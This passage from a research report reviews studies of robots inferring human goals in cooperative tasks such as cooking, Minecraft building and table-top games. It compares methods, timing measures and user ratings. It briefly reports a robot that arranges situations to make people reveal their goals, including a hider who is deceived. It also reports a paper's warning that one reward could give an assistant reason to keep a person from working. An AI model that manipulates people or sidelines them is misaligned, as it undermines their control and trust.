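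Suppose C falls from 1 to 0.5 over ten turns, and the robot gives four dishes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. H ÷ log n is then 0.92, so the robot may ask again two turns after its last question. If the robot instead gives one dish a probability of 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each, H ÷ log n is 0.42 and the robot never asks.

The rule ignores how serious a mistake would be. With two goals, the belief of 0.92 at which acting became better than asking in the first example corresponds to C = 0.40, and the belief of 0.98 for serious mistakes corresponds to C = 0.14. BALI uses the same C whether the robot might add the wrong garnish or ruin the dish. Ghose and colleagues describe the rule as weighing the expected information against the interruption, but the formula compares the interruption penalty C with all of the robot's uncertainty, including any that no question could remove.

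The program picks the question that it estimates will leave the least uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. For simplicity, it treats every answer as equally likely, which can lead it to a worse question. Suppose oatmeal, stew, parfait and smoothie are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking "warm or chilled?" always leaves two dishes, or 1 bit. Asking whether the person needs the blender identifies the smoothie if the answer is yes, but leaves three dishes if it is no. Since "no" is three times as likely, this leaves 1.19 bits on average. Treating both answers as equally likely gives 0.79 bits instead, so the program would choose the blender question. A builder can avoid this by weighting each answer by its probability under the current belief.

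#### The simulated trials

The researchers tested BALI in 967 simulated trials. They had a language model propose 50 food preferences, such as "savoury" and "breakfast", and matched them by hand to 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. Each trial used a pair of preferences with at least one recipe in common, and the simulated person made one of those recipes. The recipes took 23 steps on average. The simulated person never made mistakes, so the robot caused every extra step. The table gives results for trials in which the robot had no list of recipes.

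| System | Extra steps | Most likely goal correct | Goal among the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Large language model alone | 11.4 | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Person's actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD (dialogue only) | 13.4 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
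| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

GOOD, the system from *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, identified the goal about as often as BALI did without questions, but its robot took almost three times as many unnecessary steps. GOOD chooses an action for the single most likely goal, while BALI adds up the scores from all the plausible goals, much as hindsight optimization averages over them. This difference in method probably explains part of the gap, though BALI also looks several steps ahead and considers the person's past actions.

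Asking questions improved the robot's inferences much more than its actions. An average of 1.9 questions per trial raised the share of correct top guesses by about 20 percentage points but removed only one or two of the remaining five extra steps. Whether the questions are worth asking depends on how the person feels about being interrupted, which can't be measured with a simulated person.

In trials with questions, the robot's last wrong guess reportedly came 6 to 7 percent of the way through, which is hard to reconcile with the report that it was right 79 percent of the time. If it had guessed correctly from then on, it would have been right more than 90 percent of the time.

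In further trials where the robot had the full list of 30 recipes, BALI took 1.9 extra steps without questions and 1.6 with them. When it also had a library of ways to carry out each recipe, it took 0.12 extra steps without questions and none with them. A designer who can write down the recipes and their possible step orders therefore gains more by doing so than by letting the robot ask questions.

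#### The three real trials

Ghose and colleagues also ran BALI on a robot arm in three trials with members of their research group who had not worked on the project. The participants used mock ingredients and said each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognise actions by camera. One participant asked for something quick and began a smoothie, but the robot started blending when it should still have been fetching ingredients. Another wanted something healthy and began a vegetable salad. The robot asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl, and her answer helped it choose suitable steps, although she marked a later one, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake.

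The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to calculate each step, even with the small language model and a tree only two actions deep. In the example at the start of this section, correct help saved 10 seconds, so this delay would cancel the benefit. BALI might still be useful where each step takes a minute or more, or where the robot can calculate while the person is busy. The researchers suggest speeding it up by removing more of the unlikely actions and reusing earlier scores.

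### Actions that lead people to reveal their goals

A robot can also get information about a person's goal without asking a question. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, September 2026) describes a robot that arranges the work so that the person's next action will distinguish between the possible goals.

A critical decision point is a situation in which people with different goals would do different things. To find these points, a program predicts what a person would do next under each goal, measures how much the predictions differ for each pair of goals, and adds up the differences. If people would fetch water next whatever their goal, the total is zero and watching them do it won't help the robot infer the goal.

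Suppose a person and a robot are gathering vegetables for either a salad or a stew, and the robot doesn't know which. Putting something in the pan could be a mistake, but fetching the remaining vegetables helps with either dish. It also leaves the person with only the steps specific to her dish. She then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, and the robot learns which dish she is making.

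The robot looks four actions ahead, considering the five most likely actions at each point, and scores up to 625 possible futures. The score combines how many goals an action would suit with how much the person's response would change the robot's belief, weighting the second ten times as heavily. As printed, the general algorithm selects the lowest total even though informative situations have high scores, so the signs need checking before implementation.

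In simulated cooking with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, the new method added 0.7 unnecessary steps. A robot that sought only information, with a bonus for favoring the most likely recipe, added 7.0, because it would fetch an onion or a tomato to learn something whether or not the recipe needed one. An earlier version of the new method, which ignored what had already happened, added 9.5. *Bayesian Delegation*, which updates its belief but doesn't act to reveal the goal, added 11.0. Ghose and colleagues found that removing either part of the new method's score made its results worse.

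The comparison favours the new method in some ways. The simulated person followed the same recipe structures that the researchers used to train the robot's goal predictor, never made a mistake and never changed her mind. None of the robots could ask a question or wait, so they had to act on every turn, even when they were very uncertain about what she was making. The size of the advantage may also depend on the details of the test. In the BALI trials with a full list of recipes, a version of the earlier method added only 2.1 steps, compared with 9.5 here.

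The researchers also ran two demonstrations on a real robot arm, with one of them as the partner. When she made a kale and tomato smoothie, the new method took one unnecessary step and the other methods took seven to ten. When she made a nut and chocolate parfait, the new method took three unnecessary steps, because it fetched strawberries and blueberries she didn't want, and the others took eight to ten. The demonstrations show that the method can run on a robot, but not how an ordinary cook would respond to it.

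The same approach works on people who want to hide their goals. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot let a hider see it near a critical decision point. The hider took evasive action, but once the robot moved out of sight, the hider continued towards the hiding place and so revealed where it was. In 30 real trials, with a researcher steering the hider, this robot caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. A robot that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that simply chased the hider took 24 steps longer. Getting a cook to reveal which dish she is making is harmless, especially if the robot does useful work in the process, but designers should consider whether users would object to being manipulated for information, and whether asking openly would work as well.

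### Assistance games

The methods above treat helping and gathering information as separate aims that the designer must balance. In an assistance game, both partners want the same result but only the person knows what it is, and a single calculation accounts for both aims. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014), who called it a hidden-goal Markov decision process, and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

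At each step, the person and the robot both act, and both receive the same reward R. This depends on the situation s, the person's action h, the robot's action r and the goal θ. Both try to maximise the expected total:

R(s₁, h₁, r₁; θ) + γ × R(s₂, h₂, r₂; θ) + γ² × R(s₃, h₃, r₃; θ) + …

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The person can base her actions on θ, but the robot has to rely on what it has seen so far. If the robot can ask questions, it needs no separate rule for when to ask. A question that takes 2 seconds now and prevents a 15-second mistake later increases the expected total reward, so the robot asks it. For the same reason, it may fetch the remaining vegetables before committing to salad or stew.

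Once the designer has a model of how the person behaves, finding the robot's best strategy is a planning problem with one decision-maker, the robot, and one hidden fact, the goal. Unlike hindsight optimization, the full solution accounts for what the robot will learn later, but it is hard to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues write that earlier work had handled only small problems, with around ten or fewer goals in simple two-dimensional worlds.

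#### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger problem in the block-building game Minecraft. A player and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the player can see the plan. With ten types of block, including air, there are about 10^400 possible houses. The assistant can place a block, break one, move or do nothing, but it can't ask questions. A correct block earns a point and an incorrect one loses a point, so by the earlier formula the assistant should place a block as soon as the block is more likely to be right than wrong. Some work, such as digging out the foundations, requires very little knowledge of the plan, while the final decorations require a great deal.

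They first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even with adjustments, such as rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, it built only about 7 percent of the house. The paper warns that this reward could be dangerous, because it gives an assistant a reason to keep the person from working so that it can do the work itself.

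The AssistanceZero method separates inferring the goal from choosing an action. It builds on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network takes the game so far as input and outputs promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of the points still to come, a probability for each type of block at each location, and a prediction of the person's next action. AssistanceZero uses these outputs to simulate many possible continuations. After each simulated action by the person, it estimates the goal again, so its plans can take into account what it would learn from that action.

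In tests with a simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and reduced the player's actions from 200 to 158. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had evidently learned to choose good actions without it. That would be useful for a robot, which can't spend long on each decision.

#### Modelling the player

The assistant has to learn from a simulated player because training takes far more games than real people could play. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of that player. Two chose actions purely to build the house efficiently, and both finished at least 96 percent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 percent for real people. One of these two approximated the noisily rational model described earlier, and it was the worst of the eight at predicting what real people did. Models that imitated recordings of five people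 predicted actions well, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly.

Combining imitation with planning gave the best results. A model that did both predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation and built about as fast as people did. Assistants that trained with such models also worked best with the other simulated players, while those that trained with the two efficient models did worst. A robot builder who uses the noisily rational model to predict what people will do in long tasks should therefore check it against recordings of real people first.

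#### The human study

Sixteen people each built a house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were done in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. Participants didn't know which assistant they were working with. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human.

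People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others.

The study counted people's actions but did not measure how quickly they finished or how much attention the assistant required. Learning from corrections is also easier in Minecraft, where anyone can remove a wrong block in a moment. People would sometimes correct a kitchen robot only after it had put the pasta in the wrong sauce. The designer would have to penalize such mistakes by much more than one point, and the robot would then need to be surer of the goal before it helped.

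## Testing whether goal inference helps: the measures and the 2016 experiment

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant might have looked better or worse if they had also timed the work. An evaluator should therefore decide before the trial what counts as help.

### Timing the team

Completion time is the obvious measure and often the most important one, but it doesn't show who did the work or how long anyone stood waiting. Hoffman's *Evaluating fluency in human–robot collaboration* (2019) sets out finer measures of fluency, meaning how well the actions of person and robot mesh in time. Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel (2019), in *MAD-TN*, define his four timing measures and add the last two in this table:

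| Measure | What the evaluator times |
|---|---|
| Human idle time | Time when the person is doing nothing |
| Robot idle time | Time when the robot is doing nothing |
| Concurrent activity | Time when both are working |
| Functional delay | From the end of one partner's step to the start of the other partner's next step, if it depends on the first |
| Concurrent inactivity | Time when both are doing nothing |
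| Resource delay | From when one partner is ready to use an object to when the object becomes available |

Suppose a person takes 10 seconds to fill a jug that the robot will carry to the table, and the robot needs 2 seconds to reach the tap. If the robot sets off at 12 seconds, the functional delay is 2 seconds. It arrives at 14 seconds, when the jug has been full for 4 seconds, so the resource delay is −4 seconds. If it sets off at 7 seconds instead, the functional delay is −3 seconds, because it started before the person finished. It arrives at 9 seconds and waits 1 second for the jug, so the resource delay is 1 second.

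Functional delay is the timing measure closest to what goal inference is supposed to improve, and it seems to matter to people. Hoffman showed people videos of a simulated team and asked how fluent it looked. According to Isaacson and colleagues, functional delay correlated most strongly with the answers, while robot idle time and concurrent activity did not correlate significantly. The result for human idle time is unclear. In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) first report that Hoffman's viewers saw more fluency when the person was idle for longer, perhaps because a rest looked like a benefit, but later write that Hoffman found no significant effect.

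Weiss and colleagues ran a similar test with videos of a real robot. For each timing measure, about 50 people watched three videos and rated eight statements after each one. Most ratings hardly changed. When the functional delay went from 7.7 percent of the task time to −5.0 percent, there was weak evidence of a change on two of the statements. The clearest effect came when both partners worked at the same time for 49 percent of the task instead of 28 percent. Viewers then agreed more strongly that the team worked fluently, and their ratings were 18 times as probable if the videos made a difference as if they made none.

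These people were only watching, and Isaacson and colleagues suspect that someone whose own work stops while a robot catches up may resent a delay that a viewer would miss. Ratings may not reflect delays, so an evaluator who wants to know about them should time them.

The evaluator should also count how many steps each partner completes and how often both go for the same step. These conflicts waste one partner's journey and are a direct sign that the robot failed to anticipate the person. The number of steps each partner completes is harder to interpret, because a robot can raise its own count by taking steps the person was about to do anyway.

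### Asking people

Liu and colleagues based their questionnaire on Hoffman's work. People rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and each scale had two or three statements. The robots differed in colour so that people could tell them apart.

| Scale | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Fluency | "The human-robot team with the [color] robot worked fluently together." |
| Contribution | "The [color] robot contributed equally to the team performance." |
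| Trust | "I trusted the [color] robot to do the right thing at the right time." |
| Capability | "I am confident in the ability of the [color] robot to help me." |
| Perceptiveness | "The [color] robot perceived accurately what my goals were." |

Two statements were reversed, so that agreeing with them counted against the robot. One was that the robot did not understand what the person was trying to accomplish. Reversed statements help catch people who agree with everything.

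An evaluator shouldn't put much weight on small differences between such scales. The HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) finds that Hoffman's published eight-statement scale meets 6 of 13 guidelines for developing a questionnaire. In particular, the scale lacks a factor analysis, the standard statistical check on which statements measure the same thing. According to Weiss and colleagues, Hoffman thought later studies could drop one of the eight statements, that the human was the most important member of the team.

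Questioning people before they meet the robot can also help. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), ten participants said beforehand that they would trust a robot with simple tasks, but they were less willing to work with one and had lower expectations of its ability to recognise intentions. If people with such expectations later rate a robot as perceptive, the rating may partly reflect relief that it did better than they expected.

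Ratings of the robot also leave out how hard the person had to work. *Real-time human progress estimation with online dynamic time warping for collaborative robotics* measures this in an assembly task with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The questionnaire includes questions about how mentally demanding the task was and how hurried the person felt.

### The task in the 2016 experiment

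Liu and colleagues tested goal inference in a web game. Each layout had five or six tasks, shown as circles, and the person and a virtual robot had to finish them all as quickly as possible. Either partner could complete a one-agent task by reaching it. A joint task needed both partners there at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. The partners moved at the same constant speed and could not communicate.

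The participant clicked on a task, and her figure on the screen moved there. When it arrived, she chose the next one. The robot had to decide which tasks to do itself and in what order, which is a version of the travelling salesman problem with two travellers. It found the plan with the shortest completion time using an optimisation program that combines yes-or-no choices, such as who takes which task, with quantities such as arrival times.

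While the person was moving, the predictive robot used the noisily rational likelihood described earlier to infer her most likely goal. If that goal did not fit its plan, the robot ran the program again with the goal fixed as her first task, assuming that she would follow the best joint plan from then on. The robot always acted on the most likely goal, even if it was only slightly more likely than the others.

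Suppose a person and a robot start side by side and move at one metre a second. There is a one-agent task 5 metres to the left, another 5 metres to the right, and a joint task 12 metres straight ahead. The best plan is for each partner to do one of the one-agent tasks and then travel 13 metres to the joint task, which takes 18 seconds. The robot plans to go right, but the person goes right as well.

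A robot with perfect knowledge of her goal turns left at once, and the team still finishes in 18 seconds. A robot that needs one second to infer her goal has to walk back, and the team finishes in 20 seconds. A reactive robot reaches the right-hand task when she does and only then replans. One of them has to walk 10 metres to the left-hand task and 13 more to the joint task, so the team needs 28 seconds. A fixed robot goes straight to the joint task and waits for her, so she has to do the left-hand task herself, and the team also needs 28 seconds.

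### How the experiment compared the robots

Every participant worked with a fixed robot, a reactive robot and a predictive robot. For half of the participants, the predictive robot received the person's goal as soon as she clicked on it. For the other half, it had to infer the goal from the movement of her figure. Comparing the reactive robot with the predictive robot that received the goal shows how much it helps to know the goal early. The difference between the two predictive robots shows how much of that benefit is lost to inference errors. Few studies of goal inference include a robot with perfect knowledge of the goal, although adding one to a virtual task takes almost no effort.

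If the figure had moved in a straight line, the Bayesian robot would have inferred almost every goal immediately. Liu and colleagues therefore made the figure start off to one side and gradually correct its course, which also looks more like how people walk.

They recruited 234 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the results of 196, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and six because of an experimental error. After four practice trials, each person completed 15 layouts once with each of the three robots, for a total of 45 trials. The order of the robots and layouts varied, as did each robot's colour. People earned small bonuses for fast trials. After every nine trials, they chose the robot they preferred, and at the end they filled in the questionnaire.

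### Results

The Bayesian robot had the wrong goal in 27 percent of time steps on average, ranging from 15 to 41 percent depending on the layout. The table gives conflicts as percentages and compares each robot with the reactive one on every other measure.

| Measure | Fixed | Reactive | Bayesian predictive | Predictive with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 0.52 s slower | – | 0.47 s faster | 0.69 s faster |
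| Both went for the same one-agent task | 18.1% | 14.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| One-agent tasks the robot completed, out of 39 | 1.2 fewer | – | 4.0 more | 2.3 more |
| Average rating on the seven-point scales | 0.72 lower | – | 0.91 higher | 1.44 higher |

The Bayesian robot thus saved about two thirds as much time as the robot with perfect knowledge. Comparing the two predictive robots directly gives a slightly larger gap in completion time, 0.34 seconds instead of 0.22, because a different group of people worked with each, and the two groups' times also differed a little with the other robots.

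The half-second saving was at least 2.6 percent of an average trial. People spent an average of 14.7 minutes on the whole session, which leaves at most 18 seconds for each of the 49 trials, including practice. The effect was also very consistent, and chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

The share of people who chose the predictive robot rose over the session, while the shares for the other two robots fell. In the final ranking, people preferred the predictive robot to the reactive one and the reactive robot to the fixed one. The ranking did not differ significantly between people whose predictive robot had perfect knowledge and those whose robot made mistakes, though nobody worked with both kinds.

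The ratings differed between robots by about the same amount on all five scales. Early adaptation may have improved fluency, contribution, trust, capability and perceptiveness equally, or people may have formed one general opinion of each robot and repeated it in every answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it supports the conclusion that people liked the predictive robot better but provides little evidence of why.

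The Bayesian robot completed 1.7 more tasks out of 39 than the robot with perfect knowledge, which Liu and colleagues had expected to complete the most. They suggest that when the Bayesian robot inferred the wrong goal, it did another one-agent task instead, but they did not test this.

The conflict figures fit that suggestion. Liu and colleagues gave the robot no credit for a task that both partners reached together. If the percentages are shares of the 39 one-agent tasks, there were about 5.1 fewer such collisions with the perfect-knowledge robot than with the reactive one, and the robot and the person divided those tasks. With the Bayesian robot, collisions fell by only 2.3, but the robot completed 4.0 more tasks. The other 1.7 must have been tasks the person would otherwise have done. The robot did more of the work, but the team was slower than with perfect knowledge, so the robot's share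 of the work is a poor measure of its usefulness.

### Why the errors cost so little

The robot that inferred people's goals did better than the one that didn't, even though it was wrong more than a quarter of the time. This surprised Liu and colleagues, who attribute it partly to how quickly the robot replanned. Whenever the person departed from the plan, the robot made the best plan from the new situation, so an error lasted only until the person's movement revealed it.

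The example above can be used to limit the delay that a wrong inference can cause. Suppose the person goes left, as the robot planned, but her curved path leads the robot to infer for one second that she is going right. The robot moves left for that second, then turns around. It reaches the right-hand task after 7 seconds instead of 5, and the team finishes in 20 seconds instead of 18. A robot that can turn instantly never loses more than two seconds for each second it spends going the wrong way, because it can retrace its path.

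The time actually lost was far below that limit. In a trial with 10 seconds of movement, a robot that was wrong 27 percent of the time could lose up to 5.4 seconds, but the measured times of the two predictive robots differed by about a third of a second at most. Most of the wrong inferences must therefore have made little difference to where the robot should go next. For instance, if the robot is closest to a task on the left, it should probably take that task whether the person is heading for the first or the second task on the right.

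The game also required the team to visit every circle on the screen, so even a robot that completely misread the person usually did something the team needed. Similarly, a kitchen robot that could fetch only items on tonight's list could at worst fetch them in a poor order.

Acting on a small lead in probability makes sense under these conditions. If wrong help wastes 2 seconds and correct help saves 8, then by the earlier formula the robot should act instead of waiting once the probability that its help is correct exceeds 0.20. Where mistakes have worse consequences, the same policy could do harm, and the experiment provides no evidence that a 27 percent error rate would be acceptable.

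### Limits of the experiment

Participants chose where their figures went but not how they got there, so they couldn't hesitate, change their minds, or swerve when the robot turned towards them. This removes the loop that Dragan and Srinivasa describe, in which the robot's help changes the behaviour it uses as evidence, and makes the error rate depend on the curve the researchers chose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and planned a study in which people would steer with the arrow keys.

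The timer stopped while people were choosing a task, so the completion times would not show whether a robot that kept changing direction made that choice harder.

Liu and colleagues generated layouts at random, simulated the reactive and Bayesian robots on them, and kept only those where the two were likely to perform differently. They included layouts that should suit each robot, so the selection was not a way of favouring the Bayesian one. However, the average saving of 0.47 seconds applies to this selection, and many ordinary layouts would probably show a smaller difference.

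The questionnaire results have a separate weakness, because the study encouraged people to look for differences between the robots. People compared three robots side by side, and the researchers repeatedly asked them to name a favourite. One attention check asked whether they had paid attention to how the robots differed in helpfulness. If some people failed it because the robots had seemed much alike to them, excluding them would have made the differences in ratings look larger.

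The experiment also didn't test whether the robot needed Bayesian inference. All three robots used the same planner, so the comparison isolates the effect of knowing the goal earlier. But a much simpler rule, like the one that nearly matched inverse planning in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's mazes, might have worked about as well on a screen with six circles.

Finally, unlike a virtual robot, a real one has to slow down to turn, takes noticeable time to replan and can hurt people. Liu and colleagues speculate that adaptation will matter even more in real situations, where people are under stress, but their data can't support that.

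### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with the same tasks and robots. The closest physical test is in *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Felip, Gonzalez-Aguirre and Nachman, 2022). A person and a robot arm on opposite sides of a table packed 16 cubes into a shared box. The robot inferred which cube the person was reaching for by comparing the path of her hand with simulated reaches to 9,100 points on the table.

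The baseline robot started its next reach when the person began to pull her hand back from the box. The predictive robot started as soon as it predicted with enough confidence that she was reaching for something well away from its own target. Both robots waited for her hand to leave the box before putting anything in.

| | Baseline | Predictive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 40.7 s | 36.5 s |
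| Functional delay | −0.85 s | −2.91 s |
| Robot idle time | 1.09 s | 0.62 s |
| Human idle time | 2.02 s | 0.97 s |

The last three rows are apparently averages per turn. The person alone took 57.1 seconds and the robot alone 64.6. If the two had worked side by side at those speeds without getting in each other's way, they would have finished in about 30 seconds. Prediction therefore recovered about 40 percent of the time the baseline team lost to taking turns.

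This is encouraging, because the robot, the cubes and the errors were all real. But Felip and colleagues ran each method only ten times, and they don't state how many people took part. The baseline times also varied widely. If the spreads they report are standard deviations and the runs were independent, a difference of 4.2 seconds would arise by chance a little under one time in ten. The reductions in functional delay and human idle time are much clearer. There was no questionnaire, so the test doesn't show whether people liked the robot's early movements.

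Two studies from 2026 partly support the idea that goal inference helps. In *Visual Proactivity*, people rated robots that anticipated their goals higher than a reactive robot on contribution, fluency and doing the right thing at the right time. *When May I Help You?* compared a proactive robot with a reactive one in group puzzles. Among participants who had used robots before, the third puzzle took an average of 247 seconds with the proactive robot and 599 with the reactive one. That result comes from one puzzle and 36 of the 56 participants, so it needs repeating.

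The strongest evidence against a general benefit comes from *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The study removed the main limitation of the 2016 experiment by letting people steer the figure on the screen continuously, using a camera that tracked their hand. The person and a virtual robot collected as many diamonds as they could in 45 seconds without colliding. There were no joint tasks. The researchers analysed data from 21 people, who each played four games with each of three robots.

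The "naive" robot always went for the diamond closest to itself. The second robot used Bayes' rule to infer which diamond the person wanted and went for the closest of the others. Pandya and colleagues call this robot reactive, but in this report's terms it was predictive, because it adapted while the person was still moving. The third robot, which they call proactive, also predicted how the person would respond to its choice. It tried to lead when the person seemed undecided, and otherwise tried not to change their mind.

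| | Naive | Infers the goal | Also predicts the person's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds collected | 18.9 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| Hesitation before each reach | 0.95 s | 1.20 s | 0.87 s |

The team with the robot that inferred goals collected about 20 percent fewer diamonds than the team with the naive robot. People rated the goal-inferring robot much higher for taking account of what they wanted, but they also hesitated longer with it. The timer in the 2016 experiment would have left out this kind of hesitation because it stopped whenever people were choosing.

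Pandya and colleagues think that people did well with the naive robot because they could easily predict it. It committed to a diamond at once, and they took another. Their earlier simulations support this. With a simulated person who never gave way, the robot that inferred goals doubled the team's score, from 3.2 to 6.4. With a simulated person who watched the robot and avoided its target, the naive robot did better, scoring 7.7 to the other's 4.8. The real participants evidently behaved more like the second simulated person, and reported often changing their choice because of the naive robot.

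The two experiments are compatible because they used different baseline robots. The fixed robot in the 2016 experiment followed a plan made at the start, which the person had no way of knowing. Pandya and colleagues' naive robot followed a rule that anyone could work out within a few seconds. Evaluators should include a robot like this in any test of goal inference, because the person may be able to adapt to the robot faster than the robot can adapt to the person.

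## When measured results and people's ratings disagree

People's ratings matched the team's results in the 2016 experiment but not in Pandya and colleagues' diamond game. Evaluators can't assume either pattern will hold, because a team's speed and people's approval of the robot depend partly on different things.

### Early studies of anticipation

*Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) reports one of the first experiments on anticipation, in which people built carts with a simulated robot on a screen. The person brought parts to a workbench, and the robot fetched the tool to join them, such as a welder or a wrench. The anticipatory robot counted which tools the team had needed after each stage of assembly and used the counts to calculate the expected time of each possible next action, including waiting. The reactive robot fetched a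 tool only after it saw which parts were on the bench.

Each of 32 people built ten carts with one of the two robots, and 27 of them produced usable timings. The fastest cart that each person built was significantly faster with the anticipatory robot, but the average cart was not. The ratings, on seven-point scales, differed much more clearly:

| Statement | Reactive robot | Anticipatory robot |
|---|---|---|
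| The robot contributed to the team's success | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| The robot contributed to fluency | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| The robot seemed committed to the team's success | 2.8 | 5.0 |

Nobody worked with both robots, so these differences can't come from participants comparing the two, as they might have in the 2016 experiment. Several people in the reactive group complained without prompting that the robot failed to anticipate them. One wrote that it "seemed more like an assembly tool than a team member."

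The timings don't rule out that anticipation saved time. The average time was shorter with the anticipatory robot, and some people slowed its learning by changing their building order to see how it would respond. In a pilot run with one experienced, consistent person, anticipation cut the time per cart from about 27 seconds to 22.

Hoffman and Breazeal suggest that fluency may be separate from task time, and their detailed timings may help explain how. In the second half of the session, the total delay between the person putting down parts and the robot using its tool was about 14 seconds per cart with the reactive robot and 7 with the anticipatory one. Yet people in both groups were idle for about the same share of their time, presumably because they could fetch the next part while the robot was on its way. The anticipatory robot's promptness may have impressed people even when it did little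 to reduce their waiting.

Hoffman and Breazeal's follow-up with a physical robot, *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, found significant gains in both efficiency and ratings. People described the anticipatory robot in more positive and more human terms, but they also blamed and belittled themselves more, which a questionnaire about only the robot would not measure.

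Huang and Mutlu (2016), in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, used gaze instead of past behaviour. Their robot arm played a café worker, and 24 people in eye-tracking glasses ordered smoothies from it by naming five fruits, one at a time, from a menu of twelve. The program estimated which fruit a person would name next from their glances. When its confidence was high enough, the arm moved part of the way towards that fruit, and further when confidence was higher, but it never picked anything up before the person asked.

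The program correctly predicted only 56 percent of the requests, but the arm grasped the fruit an average of 6.3 seconds after the request, compared with 8.8 seconds for a robot that waited to be told. Even when the prediction was wrong, the average was 7.4 seconds. Many of the wrong predictions were for a fruit next to the right one, so the arm had already covered much of the distance.

People rated the anticipatory robot as more aware of their choices (5.1 versus 4.0 or slightly less), but did not rate it as more intentional or intelligent. In interviews, eight said they preferred it and two preferred the robot that waited. One of the two called it "freaky" that the anticipatory robot could almost guess what they wanted. The other objected that the anticipatory robot had set off in the wrong direction before hearing the order. A high awareness rating is not necessarily praise, since someone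 who dislikes having a robot track their gaze could also give one.

### Hindsight optimization with a joystick

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) reported the first user study of hindsight optimization, which helps with all the candidate goals at once. Ten people with robotics experience steered a robot arm to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They used hindsight optimization in some trials and, in others, a version of policy blending that helped only once the arm was near an object.

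People finished faster and moved the joysticks less with hindsight optimization than with blending. But when asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated hindsight optimization 4.1 out of 7 on average and blending 4.9. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that people preferred blending. They did feel significantly less in control with hindsight optimization.

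They also noticed that they were faster. One person who said so added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own." Recordings showed that some people who liked hindsight optimization let the arm do most of the task and made only small corrections. Those who preferred blending often resisted the help.

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tried a harder task. They analysed data from 22 able-bodied people who used a robot arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled two of the arm's dimensions at a time, and people pressed a button to switch to the next pair. Participants worked with four levels of help: none, blending, hindsight optimization, and a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite itself.

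With hindsight optimization, people needed an average of 18.5 seconds. With blending, the robot gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, because it couldn't yet predict with confidence which bite they wanted. By then they had already done the most tedious part, turning the fork to point down. Hindsight optimization also led to more successful trials than blending or unaided steering.

People felt less in control with every increase in help. This time, however, they liked hindsight optimization significantly more than blending and ranked it higher. The fully autonomous robot was the fastest, so an evaluator who looked only at completion times would have chosen it. But people on average ranked it below steering unaided, although the difference was not significant. It was the only robot that ignored which food people wanted, and one person explained that "it did not account for the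 marshmallow I wanted."

### The same method in a team

Javdani and colleagues also tested hindsight optimization in a gift-wrapping task. A person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two couldn't easily work on the same box at once. One robot stamped the boxes in a random fixed order. Another waited until it was 50 percent confident which box the person had chosen, then committed to a different one. The third used hindsight optimization and kept adjusting as the person moved.

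The table gives results for 26 people, each of whom worked with all three robots. A collision means the robot's hand came too close to the person's. The ratings are average answers to eight questions on a seven-point scale. The last row combines the two rows above it, weighted by number of trials.

| | Fixed order | Predicts, then acts | Hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's completion time | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
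| Robot's completion time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Trials with a collision | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Rating, trials without a collision | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Rating, trials with a collision | 4.4 | 4.9 | – |
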